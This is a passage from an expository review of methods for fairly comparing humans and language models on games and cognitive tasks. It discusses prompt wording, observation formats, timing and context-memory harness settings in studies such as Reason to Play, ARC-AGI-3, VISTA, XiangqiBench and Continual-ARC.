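Webson and colleagues therefore withdrew half of the earlier argument. Doing well despite an irrelevant prompt is no evidence that a model reads instructions differently from people, because people do it too. The researchers kept their concern about misleading prompts for the models they tested. Those models are now more than three years old, and GPT-4 was already closer to people than the smaller ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The finding about people doesn't date in the same way, and without it the researchers would have kept holding the models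 to a standard that people don't meet.

In a small pilot, feedback changed the effect of an instruction. Undergraduates each answered 32 items under a single instruction. In one condition they learned after each answer whether it was right, but answers were always scored on the inference task, whatever the instruction asked for. A participant told to identify paraphrases soon worked out the real task from the feedback, while another with the same instruction and no feedback went on judging paraphrases. When the instruction asked about grammar, feedback led one participant to the real task and left another confused. Only eight people received feedback, so these results are little more than anecdotes, but they suggest that a person who gets feedback and a model that gets none have not really had the same instructions, even if the wording is identical.

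### Practice for one side only

Webson and colleagues deliberately gave people no practice, and they concede that this was contrived, since most psychology experiments begin with a few familiarisation trials. They agree with Andrew Lampinen, who argued in 2022 that a bare question can also be a poor test of a language model. A model trained to continue text of every kind might plausibly follow a question with a blank space for the answer, or with a joke about the question. Later training to answer questions makes this much less of a problem for current models, but a bare question can still leave unclear which of several possible tasks the experimenter has in mind.

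In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen re-examined a grammar test on which people had seemed to do better than language models. The test used sentences such as "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are old", where "are" has to agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man", despite the other nouns in between. In the original comparison, people had received instructions and training before the test and the models had not. Lampinen gave models a short prompt with examples, containing much less than the human training, and they then did better than the people had. This reversal is very direct evidence that unequal prompting can affect a comparison. He also reanalyzed the human data and found, tentatively, that people may have done no better than chance on the most difficult sentences at first.

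Another dispute about grammar was about whether to ask the models a question at all. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked people and three language models whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models were often wrong, changed their answers when asked again, and leaned towards "yes". Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same material, but instead of asking a question they compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, much as Hu and Frank did in their work on task demands. With this method, the models did well and came close to the human judgements.

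These results are compatible because they measure different things. Dentella's experiment showed how well those models answered an explicit question about grammar, which a user might want to know. Hu's reanalysis is better evidence of what the models had learned about grammar, but the comparison with people is less equal, because the people still had to give an explicit judgement while the models didn't have to judge anything.

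### When the same words are equal treatment

Giving both players the same wording treats them equally if the wording contains everything relevant that either player learns about the task, and if both can be expected to understand it in the same way. The first condition often fails because people learn a lot outside the written instructions. For example, researchers who sort texts into categories write a codebook that defines each category, and they can give a language model the same codebook as its prompt. But human coders often also practise on sample texts and discuss their disagreements before the real work starts, so a model given only the codebook receives less instruction than they do.

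The second condition depends on the purpose of the comparison. If an employer wants to know whether a model can take over a job in which people work from a one-line request, understanding the request is part of the job, and rewording it for the model would hide a failure. When the aim is to find out which player is better at discovering the rules of a game, understanding the prompt is an extra task demand, and the experimenter should reword a prompt that the model misreads.

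Rewording the instructions must not give away part of the answer. Explaining the reply format to a model is safe, because it removes a difficulty that a person at a keyboard never had. Advice on how to discover rules is more doubtful, since finding a good way to explore is arguably part of what the games test. The same goes for strategies that designers build into a harness. When it's unclear whether a hint gives away part of the answer, the simplest solution is to give it to every player, human or AI.

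Botos and colleagues couldn't do that for people, because the human recordings already existed when they began. They could still match the conditions by giving the language models the instructions the scanned participants had heard and reporting how well the models played.

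## Differences in how the task is shown

Players given the same instructions may still receive the state of the task in different forms during play, such as a screen image, text, a list of coordinates or a grid of numbers. This form is called the observation format. Two formats can contain the same facts but require very different work from the player.

Information is present in a format if some procedure could recover it from what the player receives. It is usable if the player being tested can recover it with the time, memory and tools that the test allows. A photograph of a handwritten letter contains every word of the letter, but a word processor can't search it. The test that Hullman and colleagues propose checks only for presence. Their ideal reasoner would play equally well from any format that leaves nothing out, but real players would not.

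### One position in three formats

In *Reason to Play*, people, language models and the DDQN each received game positions, such as the opening of Zelda, in a different format.

| Format | Zelda's opening position | Work already done | Work left to the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen (people) | Coloured squares on a grid | The layout is visible at a glance | Telling objects apart, judging exact distances |
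| Object list (language models) | DARKBLUE (6, 9), ORANGE (17, 4), GREEN (8, 2) | Objects are separate, named and exactly located | Working out the layout from the numbers |
| Stack of grids (DDQN) | One grid per object type, with a 1 at the object's cell and 0 elsewhere | Objects are separate, and neighbouring cells stay next to each other | Learning what every grid means for reward |

A person looking at the screen sees separate squares, and sees that green is nearer than orange, without doing any arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2, working from a list of coordinates, had to calculate this. After its first move had taken dark blue to (6, 8), its reasoning trace gave the distance to green as |6 − 8| + |8 − 2| = 8 steps and the distance to orange as |6 − 17| + |8 − 4| = 15. Both sums are right, and a person would have had to count cells to be as exact. The list is less convenient for questions about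 the whole layout, such as whether a wall blocks a route. Someone reading it has to compare the wall's coordinates with every cell on the way, while someone looking at a screen can see whether the wall is in the way.

The stack of grids would be hard for a person to play from, but it suits the DDQN. The first three layers of its network are convolutional, so they process each cell together with its neighbours, and the array keeps neighbouring cells together. The language models' text states what the player is carrying, whereas the array, as Botos and colleagues describe it, contains only positions. The DDQN would have to infer that the player holds the key from some change in the grids, such as the orange grid going blank.

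Botos and colleagues say that the text matches what people could see. This is mostly right about which information was present, but it doesn't establish whether the text was easier or harder to use than the screen. A language model reads text far more fluently than a person reads coordinates, so there is no obvious way to put the difficulty of using the text and the screen on one scale.

### The object called GOLD

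The text also revealed slightly more than the screen did. The harness replaced the game's internal names, such as "key1" and "goal1", with colour names to hide the rules, but some colour names have other meanings. After DeepSeek V3.2 died from walking onto a gold object, its trace included the remark that the object "is called GOLD, which might be a treasure, but it killed us".

A person who sees a yellowish square might also think of treasure. But the experimenters had warned the participants that colours gave no clue to the rules, and the minimal prompt in this run did not include this warning.

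The effect was probably small. In the published excerpts the remark comes after the death, so we can't tell whether the name had attracted the model to the object. Most colour names have no such association. The replays that Botos and colleagues released also include colour assignments specific to each player, which suggests that gold could be dangerous in one run and valuable in another. If so, the name would mislead models about as often as it helped them. Arbitrary labels such as "object 7" would avoid the problem.

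### Why the DDQN no longer received pixels

In the original brain study, Tomov and colleagues gave the DDQN the colours of the pixels on the screen. People were looking at a screen too, but Botos and colleagues replaced the pixel input because it made the network learn both how to tell objects apart by colour and what those objects do. People could already tell a green square from an orange one before the experiment. Under the standard of equivalent opportunity, separating the objects for the DDQN removes a demand unrelated to discovering rules.

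The original program's display had two further faults. It stretched every level to the same size, so an object could be wide in one level and narrow in the next, and the network had to learn that both shapes were the same thing. It also subtracted the previous frame from the current one and gave the network only the difference. Anything that hadn't moved cancelled to zero, so a stationary key or door would have vanished from the input.

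How much the new format helped is unclear, because Botos and colleagues also fixed the program's other errors, changed the training schedule and searched through 256 configurations for each game. On the Zelda levels it solved, the improved DDQN still needed a median of 23,940 steps to win for the first time, compared with 62 for people, so awkward pixels can't be the main reason for the gap. EfficientZero received the same arrays as the DDQN, so the format can't explain differences between those two agents.

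### Perception in ARC-AGI-3

Many language models now accept images, so an experimenter can show them a game as text or as a picture. Pictures did not always help earlier models. In 2024, Davide Paglieri and colleagues released BALROG, a benchmark built from six existing game environments, and tested models with text descriptions alone and with an image of the current state added. Several models did worse with the image. A person would find the image helpful, so a format that helps one kind of player can hinder another.

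The format has since been disputed for ARC-AGI-3, where people see coloured shapes and the standard harness gives models up to 4,096 numbers per frame. ARC Prize Foundation says it designed the games to be hard to reason about, not hard to perceive. It argues that the numbers don't hold models back, since Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a handcrafted harness and the same format.

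That result shows that the numbers contain enough information to win the game, but not that they are as easy to use as a picture. It therefore isn't enough to support the foundation's conclusion about usability. The harness also let the model write code to retrieve and transform its record of past play, and such code can make it much easier to find shapes in a grid.

A person can also see slightly more of the task than an AI agent. Some actions set off an animation, which the person watches in full, but the standard harness keeps at most seven of its intermediate frames.

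#### The case that perception governs results

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) takes the opposite view, that models fail at ARC-AGI-3 because they misperceive the games, not because they plan badly. The most direct evidence is a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game, which kept the prompt the same and showed the state in four ways. With the raw numbers, the model used between 200 and 300 actions, kept running into walls and never reached the goal. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Adding a written breakdown of the scene reduced the count to 12, and letting the model run Python code reduced it to 6. A person needs about 10 actions.

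Of these steps, only the change from numbers to a picture alters just the format. The written breakdown also identified things like gauges, and running code adds a tool. The difference between numbers and a picture is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one model playing one level once in each condition, and the paper gives ranges where a single run should produce a single count. Banwait calls the test exploratory.

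In another test, the same model ran out of actions on a harder level when it had only screenshots, but solved the level in 6 actions when it also had a briefing. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had only failed to see properly. But the briefing explained what each object was for and how the game worked. Discovering this is a large part of what the game tests, and a player who saw perfectly but didn't know the rules would have benefited just as much. The comparison isolates knowledge of the rules, much like the one between the elaborate and oracle prompts in *Reason to Play*.

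The same difficulty affects Banwait's study of presentations. Banwait wrote a 28-point answer key for the opening screens of two games, covering questions such as which object the player controls and what the goal is, and used it to score nine ways of presenting those screens. A plain text dump got 3 points and a tidied-up drawing of the scene got 8. A version with computed relations, such as how many steps away each object is, got 15. One with guesses about each object's role got 20, and the combination of drawing, relations and guesses got 25. Most of the improvement came from adding conclusions to the display. But in 14 other games with keyboard controls, the program correctly guessed which object the player controlled in only 6. Banwait also scored the presentations knowing which was which.

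Banwait built an agent around this program and ran it twice on the 25 public games. The agent scored 59.4 without the briefing and 63.5 with it. The runs also differed in their safeguards and in how they handled a full context window. In both runs, the model had a picture of the game. Banwait explicitly does not treat the difference in scores as a measured effect of perception.

Much of the disagreement with the foundation comes from how broadly Banwait uses the word "perception". The paper's term for the failure, "perceptual misinduction", covers any wrong belief about what an object is or does. By this definition, someone who sees a yellow bar clearly but thinks it is decoration, when it actually counts the remaining moves, has misperceived it. Most people would say this person hadn't worked out the rules yet. If perception means only recovering shapes and positions, Banwait's evidence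 is mainly the single trial with numbers and pictures.

#### A harness built around pictures

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) test a harness of the same name that shows a model each frame as an image, stores every frame, and lets the model look at old frames again or enlarge part of one. They added its features one at a time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and measured the model's score, out of 100, on the 25 public games.

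| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness with grids of numbers | 13.33 |
| Images in place of the numbers | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when full | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 |
| Stored frames that the model can inspect again | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

Switching to images brought the largest single gain, 34 points, but this gain is also the least certain in the table. Han and colleagues took the score of 13.33 from a published result for the standard harness, and they describe it as an external reference. They ran everything else themselves through a different interface to the model.

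They also tested the reverse, putting the grids of numbers back into the complete VISTA harness. The model scored about as well as with images and used slightly more actions. If it couldn't perceive shapes in numbers, it should have played much worse. However, the rest of the harness stayed the same, including the tool for inspecting stored frames, so the model may still have been able to look at images.

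Input length is a likely reason why the same change can be worth 34 points in one harness and almost nothing in another. A grid takes about 4,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads text, and an image takes about 308. The standard harness can send seven frames after one action, or roughly 28,000 tokens as numbers and 2,200 as images. It drops the oldest turns when the conversation passes 175,000 tokens. At seven frames per action, the numbers alone would reach that limit after about six actions, and the images after about eighty. A model that reads numbers may therefore do badly because it has lost its history, not because it can't see the shapes. Han and colleagues similarly suspect that images leave more room for reasoning. An experimenter could test the lost-history explanation by giving the image version an equally short history.

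The clearest evidence that appearance itself matters comes from a different test, in which Han and colleagues kept the full harness but drew the same games in three dimensions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped from 99.00 to 84.12, and its actions rose from 9,126 to 20,640. Unless the new camera angle hid some objects, the difference must come from how hard the pictures were to interpret. Reducing the images to 128 pixels wide also hurt performance, but 256 pixels worked about as well as 512.

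VISTA's prompt includes an instruction to finish "with as few game actions as possible", which the standard prompt lacks. The gap between 13.33 and 99.00 is therefore not due only to display and memory.

The foundation can say that numbers don't prevent a model from winning, but its own standard harness appears to make them hard to use, and scores from that harness reflect this difficulty. Banwait is right that the format can change results a great deal, but "governs" is too strong when a model with good memory and tools does about as well with numbers. In comparisons with people, the human baseline comes from players who looked at a coloured screen. Nobody has given first-time players 4,096 numbers per turn, and they would presumably do very badly.

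### A visual game turned into text

Researchers who borrow a task from psychology often have to convert it for models, because the original was made for people at a screen. Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh did this in a study of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer a choice without removing any option. They used a game in which the player spends points to reveal prizes hidden in baskets, one prize at a time, before picking a basket. People had played it as a grid on a screen. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) shows that screen beside the version for models, which is plain text with slightly altered wording and question marks for the hidden cells.

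*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a published study of fourteen models. People accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time, and several models did so 99% to 100% of the time. When the researchers made unhelpful prizes cheaper to reveal, people used that information 57% of the time, and most models used it 83% to 100% of the time. The models also searched strangely, with some opening only cells at the far left of the grid or only those along a diagonal.

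The researchers conclude that models are far more sensitive to nudges than people are, but their design can't separate this from the change of format. People see a suggestion on a screen as one item among many and can glance past it, whereas models receive it as a sentence in a text prompt and have been heavily trained to act on sentences. The preference for the far left might also come from the format, since the model reads the leftmost cell in each row of a text table first.

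Two findings suggest that the format doesn't fully explain the results. Models that reasoned more before choosing were less easily swayed and behaved more like people, even though they read the same text as the other models. And when a suggestion came late in the game, some models followed it only 7% to 13% of the time, while people followed it 25% of the time. If text made every suggestion harder to ignore, those models should have followed it more often than people did. The experiment still needs to be run with people playing the text version and with models that accept images playing from the screen.

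### A control that changed the prompt as well

A test of format should change only the format, but this is easy to get wrong. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model's side can force checkmate. Twelve language models played each position three times per condition against a strong chess program. In the "Sighted" condition, the harness sent the current board and the legal moves after every turn, and the model could try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board. Under restricted observation, the model saw the board only at the start, had to keep track of it from the list of moves, and had no copy to experiment on. The average share of games won fell from 4.15% to 1.82%.

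This result can't be attributed only to not seeing the board, because the researchers also switched to a generic prompt for blindfold play. That prompt described the standard opening position of a full game, although the first message showed the actual endgame. Models acted on that description. Among the first-turn moves that the program rejected as illegal under restricted observation, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening, compared with 2.6% in the Sighted condition. A lack of later updates can't have caused these mistakes, because the board was in the message the model had just read.

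Chai and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a smaller experiment with a single prompt for all conditions. They tested the two strongest models, each on 20 or 21 positions it had already solved at least once.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Board updates and extra commands | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Neither, same prompt | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Original restricted condition | 9.5% | 20.0% |

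With the prompt held constant, most of the drop disappeared. The samples are small, at about 60 games per figure. With board updates but no simulator, GPT-5.5 won 25.4% of its games and Gemini 33.3%, less than they won with neither. Seeing the board seems unlikely to make a player worse, so chance probably explains some of this. The weaker models, which made far more illegal moves, might also depend on the updates more than these two do. Still, the experiment shows that the original figures can't be used to estimate how much seeing the board helps.

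The main experiment had another display error, which affected both conditions. The field meant to show the model whether a move gave check read "No" all 57,000 times the harness sent it. The error didn't change which moves were legal or who won, but it gave every model false information about the position, and nobody would have found it by looking at the scores.

### Whether the game waits

A display can also differ in whether the game keeps moving while the player thinks. The game ran in real time during each sixty-second level for the participants in the scanner, but advanced one step per reply for the language models. In Chase, for example, the birds keep fleeing while a person thinks about how to catch them, but stay still while a model writes a reasoning trace thousands of characters long.

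According to Botos and colleagues, the demands that Chase places on people include reacting quickly and choosing between thinking longer and acting sooner. They say the same of Plaque Attack, in which the player shoots at advancing burgers and hot dogs. These skills have little to do with discovering rules, so in a comparison of learning ability they are extra task demands that only people face.

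The clock may affect people's step counts as well as their chances of winning. The recordings of human play include waiting as an action, so pausing to think can add steps for a person but not for a model.

It is difficult to say how much playing against the clock hurt people's results. Game speed alone doesn't explain how often they ran out of time without a single win. This happened on 46.3% of Chase levels and 7.4% of Zelda levels, as we would expect if time pressure hurts most in fast games, but it happened on only 14.2% of levels in Plaque Attack, which is also fast, and on 22.1% in Bait, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Chase is also complicated because the order of the catches matters, since the carcass of a caught bird turns into a predator if a fleeing bird touches it.

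Some benchmarks try to give people and models equal time within the game. AI GameStore, which Han and colleagues also used to test VISTA, gives people two minutes per game. Its standard procedure for models allows 120 decisions, one for each second of play, and pauses the game while the model thinks. People have to think while the game runs, but they can react several times a second, which the model can't.

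ARC-AGI-3 avoids most of this by being turn-based. Its limits on total time look very unequal, with a hard stop at 30 minutes for people and, according to Han and colleagues, 12 hours per game for models in the standard harness. The 30-minute limit probably mattered little to the typical participant, since the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The median unsuccessful attempt took 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed had stopped long before the limit. A turn-based version of the scanner games, played by new participants, would show how much the sixty-second clock held people back.

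## Differences in memory: past actions, truncation and context resets

A turn-based game gives every player time to think, but what a player works out on one turn helps on the next only if the player still has access to it. People remember their thoughts without trying, while a language model has only what its harness leaves in the context window. In 2026, ARC Prize Foundation and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much the harness should leave there.

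### Four kinds of record

During a game, a player's "memory" may include a record of what it saw, did and thought, and of what it learned on earlier levels. A harness can keep some of this and drop the rest.

Past observations show how the game has changed, and past actions help to explain why. A player can often infer its actions from the observations, since a dark-blue figure that has gone from (6, 9) to (6, 8) must have moved up. But it can't infer an action that changed nothing. A player who presses the action button beside a door and sees nothing happen learns something about the door, but the observations alone would show two identical frames, just as if the player had waited. Past reasoning contains guesses and plans, such as an intention to try the orange object on the green door. Lessons from earlier levels are rules that still hold after the layout changes.

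| Player | Observations | Actions | Reasoning | Lessons from earlier levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Own memory | Own memory | Own memory | Own memory |
| DDQN, during play | Last four or eight frames | None | None | In the weights |
| Language models, main comparison on the scanner games | All, in the context | All, in the context | All, in the context | In the context |
| Language models, original ARC-AGI-3 harness | Recent ones | Recent ones | None | Whatever the remaining text contains |

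The language models playing the scanner games had the most complete record of any player. They could look up an object's exact position from forty moves earlier, which few people could recall.

### What the original ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the benchmark's official harness handled the conversation. Each turn went roughly like this:

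1. The harness added the newest state of the game to the conversation as a grid of numbers.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a reply that named an action, sometimes with a brief note.
3. The harness passed the action to the game. It kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning.
4. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

On its tenth move, a model could see its nine earlier moves and any notes it had left, but not the reasoning behind them. It had to infer its earlier plan from that record.

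The last step is truncation. Han and colleagues give the limit in tokens instead of characters, but the two counts are nearly equal because most of the text is grids, which take about one token per character in OpenAI's models. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the window holds at most 42 turns, and fewer when an action returns several frames. Truncation removes the start of the game first, so the model lost the part in which it had learned the controls, which few people would forget during a game.

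Useful notes from the model could make up for some of this. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a change in the default prompt that explicitly invites models to write down context to carry forward. Models tested before that change could already leave notes, but the earlier prompt gave less indication that notes mattered.

### OpenAI's experiment

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings changed from the official harness. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation between turns. Compaction replaces the older conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. The score rose from 13.3% in the official harness to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

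The saving in tokens makes sense if the model had been solving the same problem repeatedly. OpenAI found that the model spent less time reasoning before each action once it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Botos and colleagues report a similar pattern for DeepSeek V3.2 playing Bait with its whole history available. Its reasoning traces were long at the start of an attempt and whenever something new happened, then shrank to a line or two while it carried out a plan. They also became shorter from level to level.

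OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from a little over a quarter of the average human score to about four-fifths of it, with no change to its weights.

OpenAI says that each of the two settings helped, but it published only their combined effect. Han and colleagues added retention and condensing in a single step when they tested VISTA, so their results don't separate the two effects either. The foundation later found an effect in the same direction as OpenAI's, which matters because OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score.

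### Public scores, semi-private scores and later models

The foundation's official scores come from a separate set of semi-private games, which it sends to companies' models under agreements that the companies won't keep the data. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with that 30.2%, but the first score is on the public games and the second is on the semi-private ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model is better. We also can't convert one score into the other. In its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on that set in the official harness, with 7.8% against 13.3%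 on the public games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in both its harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the model scored far higher with the adapter at every setting. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. On games the model solved in both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens overall.

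Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the apparent jump and the change of harness for the other 37.

In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed later models at or near the benchmark's maximum score: GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The table has one score per model and doesn't list the harness. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), adds Standard scores for three recent models.

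| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (adapter) | 37 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% (adapter) | 30 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% (adapter) | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) | 17 points |

The newer Standard scores come only from that report, although its adapter scores match the foundation's. If the Standard scores are right, the harness changes the order of the models as well as their scores, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall. Using the same harness for every model also doesn't handicap them equally, since Gemini 4 Argon loses almost three times as many points in the Standard harness as Claude Fable 5.2 appears to.

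### Two explanations for the same failures

Two months before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributed the models' failures to the models themselves. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it across 160 replays. People then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%.

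The analysis describes three common failures. Models detected an action's effect but not its purpose. They mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. They also won levels without working out why, then applied a wrong theory to the next level.

OpenAI read this analysis, looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness. This explanation fits some of the foundation's cases better than others.

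GPT-5.5 behaved much as a player would if it lost its reasoning after every move. In a game about mirrored movement, the model named the mirror effect but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was, and considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. The foundation called this a failure to compress observations into a theory. However, GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the default tests, so the foundation studied runs from a separate analysis mode, which may have differed from the scored runs in other ways.

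Opus 4.7's failure is harder to explain by forgetting. It won the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them, but the model turned its mistaken belief into a plan to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It had kept a wrong lesson from the earlier level, so a better memory could have made the failure worse.

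In another game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined these into a way to copy the target picture. The loss of reasoning between moves might have caused this. Truncation can't have done so this early, because six frames take up only about a seventh of the window.

Both explanations probably account for part of the problem. Rerunning GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the same games with their reasoning retained, and counting how many of the diagnosed failures disappear, would test this directly. GPT-6 Astra's results already show that a stronger model can overcome much of the handicap. In the Standard harness, it developed a compressed notation for its notes, in which "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and the direction it faced.

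### Whether memory belongs to the player or the harness

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize Foundation first told OpenAI that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. The foundation later gave a further reason, which treats choosing what to remember as part of the player's ability. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions.

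OpenAI considers memory part of the system that people use. It trains its models with their earlier private reasoning still in the conversation, and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore runs the model under conditions that did not occur in its training and that few customers will create.

François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings available to every customer. This would presumably exclude the handcrafted harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 so much. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.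 The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses.

OpenAI has the better case when models are compared with people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The Standard harness requires models to write down everything they will need before they forget it, which the human testers never had to do. By Millière and Rathkopf's definition, this requirement is an extra demand if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. The scores leave little doubt that it lowers performance.

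Whether note-taking is separate from the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests is more debatable. The foundation lists those abilities as exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. It also says that players must carry what they learn from one level to the next, so it could argue that taking good notes is how a language model does this. But people can do it without notes, and so can a model that retains its reasoning. The model needs notes only because the harness discards its earlier reasoning.

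The Provider Adapter doesn't exactly match human memory either. Until compaction starts, the model has an exact copy of every frame it has received, while a person has only an impression of earlier screens. The foundation also can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can't tell which lessons a model kept. The Standard harness is better for finding that out because the notes are visible. It is also more useful to a developer who needs to know how a model will perform with a bare interface.

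### Resets on purpose

Researchers sometimes clear a model's context deliberately. In their brain analysis, Botos and colleagues reset it between moments of a participant's recorded play, so no measurement could depend on the model's earlier reasoning. This suits the study of how a model represents a situation. It can't show whether the model learns as people do, because the participants remembered the whole session, and Botos and colleagues don't claim that it can.

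Despite the reset, each input must have included earlier observations as well as the current frame, because the researchers were able to shorten the history of observations in a check on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Cutting the history to a half and then to a tenth of its length made the predictions of brain activity only slightly worse.

*Reason to Play* is less clear about whether the input also included earlier actions. In its main account of the brain analysis, it says that the prompt came "without any model-generated reasoning or actions from prior steps", but in an appendix it says that the same analysis presented observations and actions, without reasoning. Both could be true if the prompt listed the participant's key presses but no actions chosen by the model. This is plausible because the prompt for playing the games contained a log of actions, but Botos and colleagues don't say so explicitly.

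The researchers argue that the input for the brain analysis was good enough to produce meaningful representations, because models can still win some levels when their context holds only observations and actions. This argument is weaker if the models had past actions in their context when they played but not when the researchers compared them with brains.

#### A learner and its wiped twin

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses a reset to measure how much memory helps. Its task comes from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark in which the solver works out from examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A learner meets 25 rules over 200 rounds. Each rule appears eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an earlier answer doesn't help. The learner can request up to eight worked examples per round. Each example or wrong answer uses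 one unit of the round's 16-unit budget, and a failed round counts as all 16.

Every learner has a twin with the same model, the same harness and the same puzzles, but with its memory wiped before each round. The share learned is

*L* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / (*U*₀ − *U*\*),

where *U* is the average share of the budget that the learner uses and *U*₀ is the twin's. *U*\* is the cost with perfect memory, which means paying what the twin pays the first time a rule appears and nothing after that. Suppose the twin uses 40% of its budget, a learner with perfect memory would use 10%, and the real learner uses 25%. Then *L* is 15/30, or 0.5. A learner whose memory misleads it can score below zero.

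After the last round, Lenton and colleagues froze each learner, gave it 100 new puzzles built on rules it had already encountered, and measured its saving as a fraction of the twin's spending. In an off-the-shelf harness called prime-agent, the small model Qwen3.5-9B saved nothing measurable (−0.01), and GLM-5.3 Flash saved 0.25. Both models saved more with a very simple program that stored the worked examples and showed them again when the rule came back. With that program, Qwen saved 0.37 and GLM saved 0.44 relative to a version without storage.

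The harness had room to store the lessons, but they often didn't reach the model when it needed them. GLM wrote down the rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six stored entries per round, chosen before the puzzle was known, so the right rule appeared only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. GPT-6 Luna, using the same harness, kept no entries for later sessions because it never marked any to be kept. Instructions to write a small program for each rule, check it, save it and reuse it raised GLM's saving to 0.74. With the same instructions, GPT-6 Luna's saving was between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on the harness. An experimenter who gives a model a notebook therefore still has to check what the model writes in it and what the harness later shows the model.

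A memory-wiped copy of the agent in the same harness is a much better control than a plain model without a harness. With its memory wiped, Qwen solved 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the prime-agent harness, compared with 31 in a simple loop that had no coding tools. Someone who compared the full harness with the simple loop would have blamed memory for a loss caused by the difficulty of operating the harness.

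None of the harnesses' text notes measurably helped the learner with rules it had never encountered. Qwen saved 0.29 on such rules after Lenton and colleagues trained its weights to imitate GLM's moves, but part of that gain came from learning to operate the harness. The models tested were mostly small and the puzzles came from the easiest ARC benchmark, so a frontier model might make better use of its notes.

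### Fresh contexts and practised people

Psychologists usually give each participant many trials in a row and cannot erase the participant's memory between them. Researchers who run the same experiment on a language model often start a new conversation for every trial. This stops one answer from influencing the next, so the trials are independent and the results are easier to analyse.

Resetting the context before each trial also keeps the model from learning from earlier trials. In an experiment with forty trials, a person reaches the last one with thirty-nine trials of practice, while the model has none. If the person's average is higher, some of the difference may come from learning during the session. Repeated trials can also lower the person's average, since people get tired and bored and may keep using a strategy that worked early but has stopped working.

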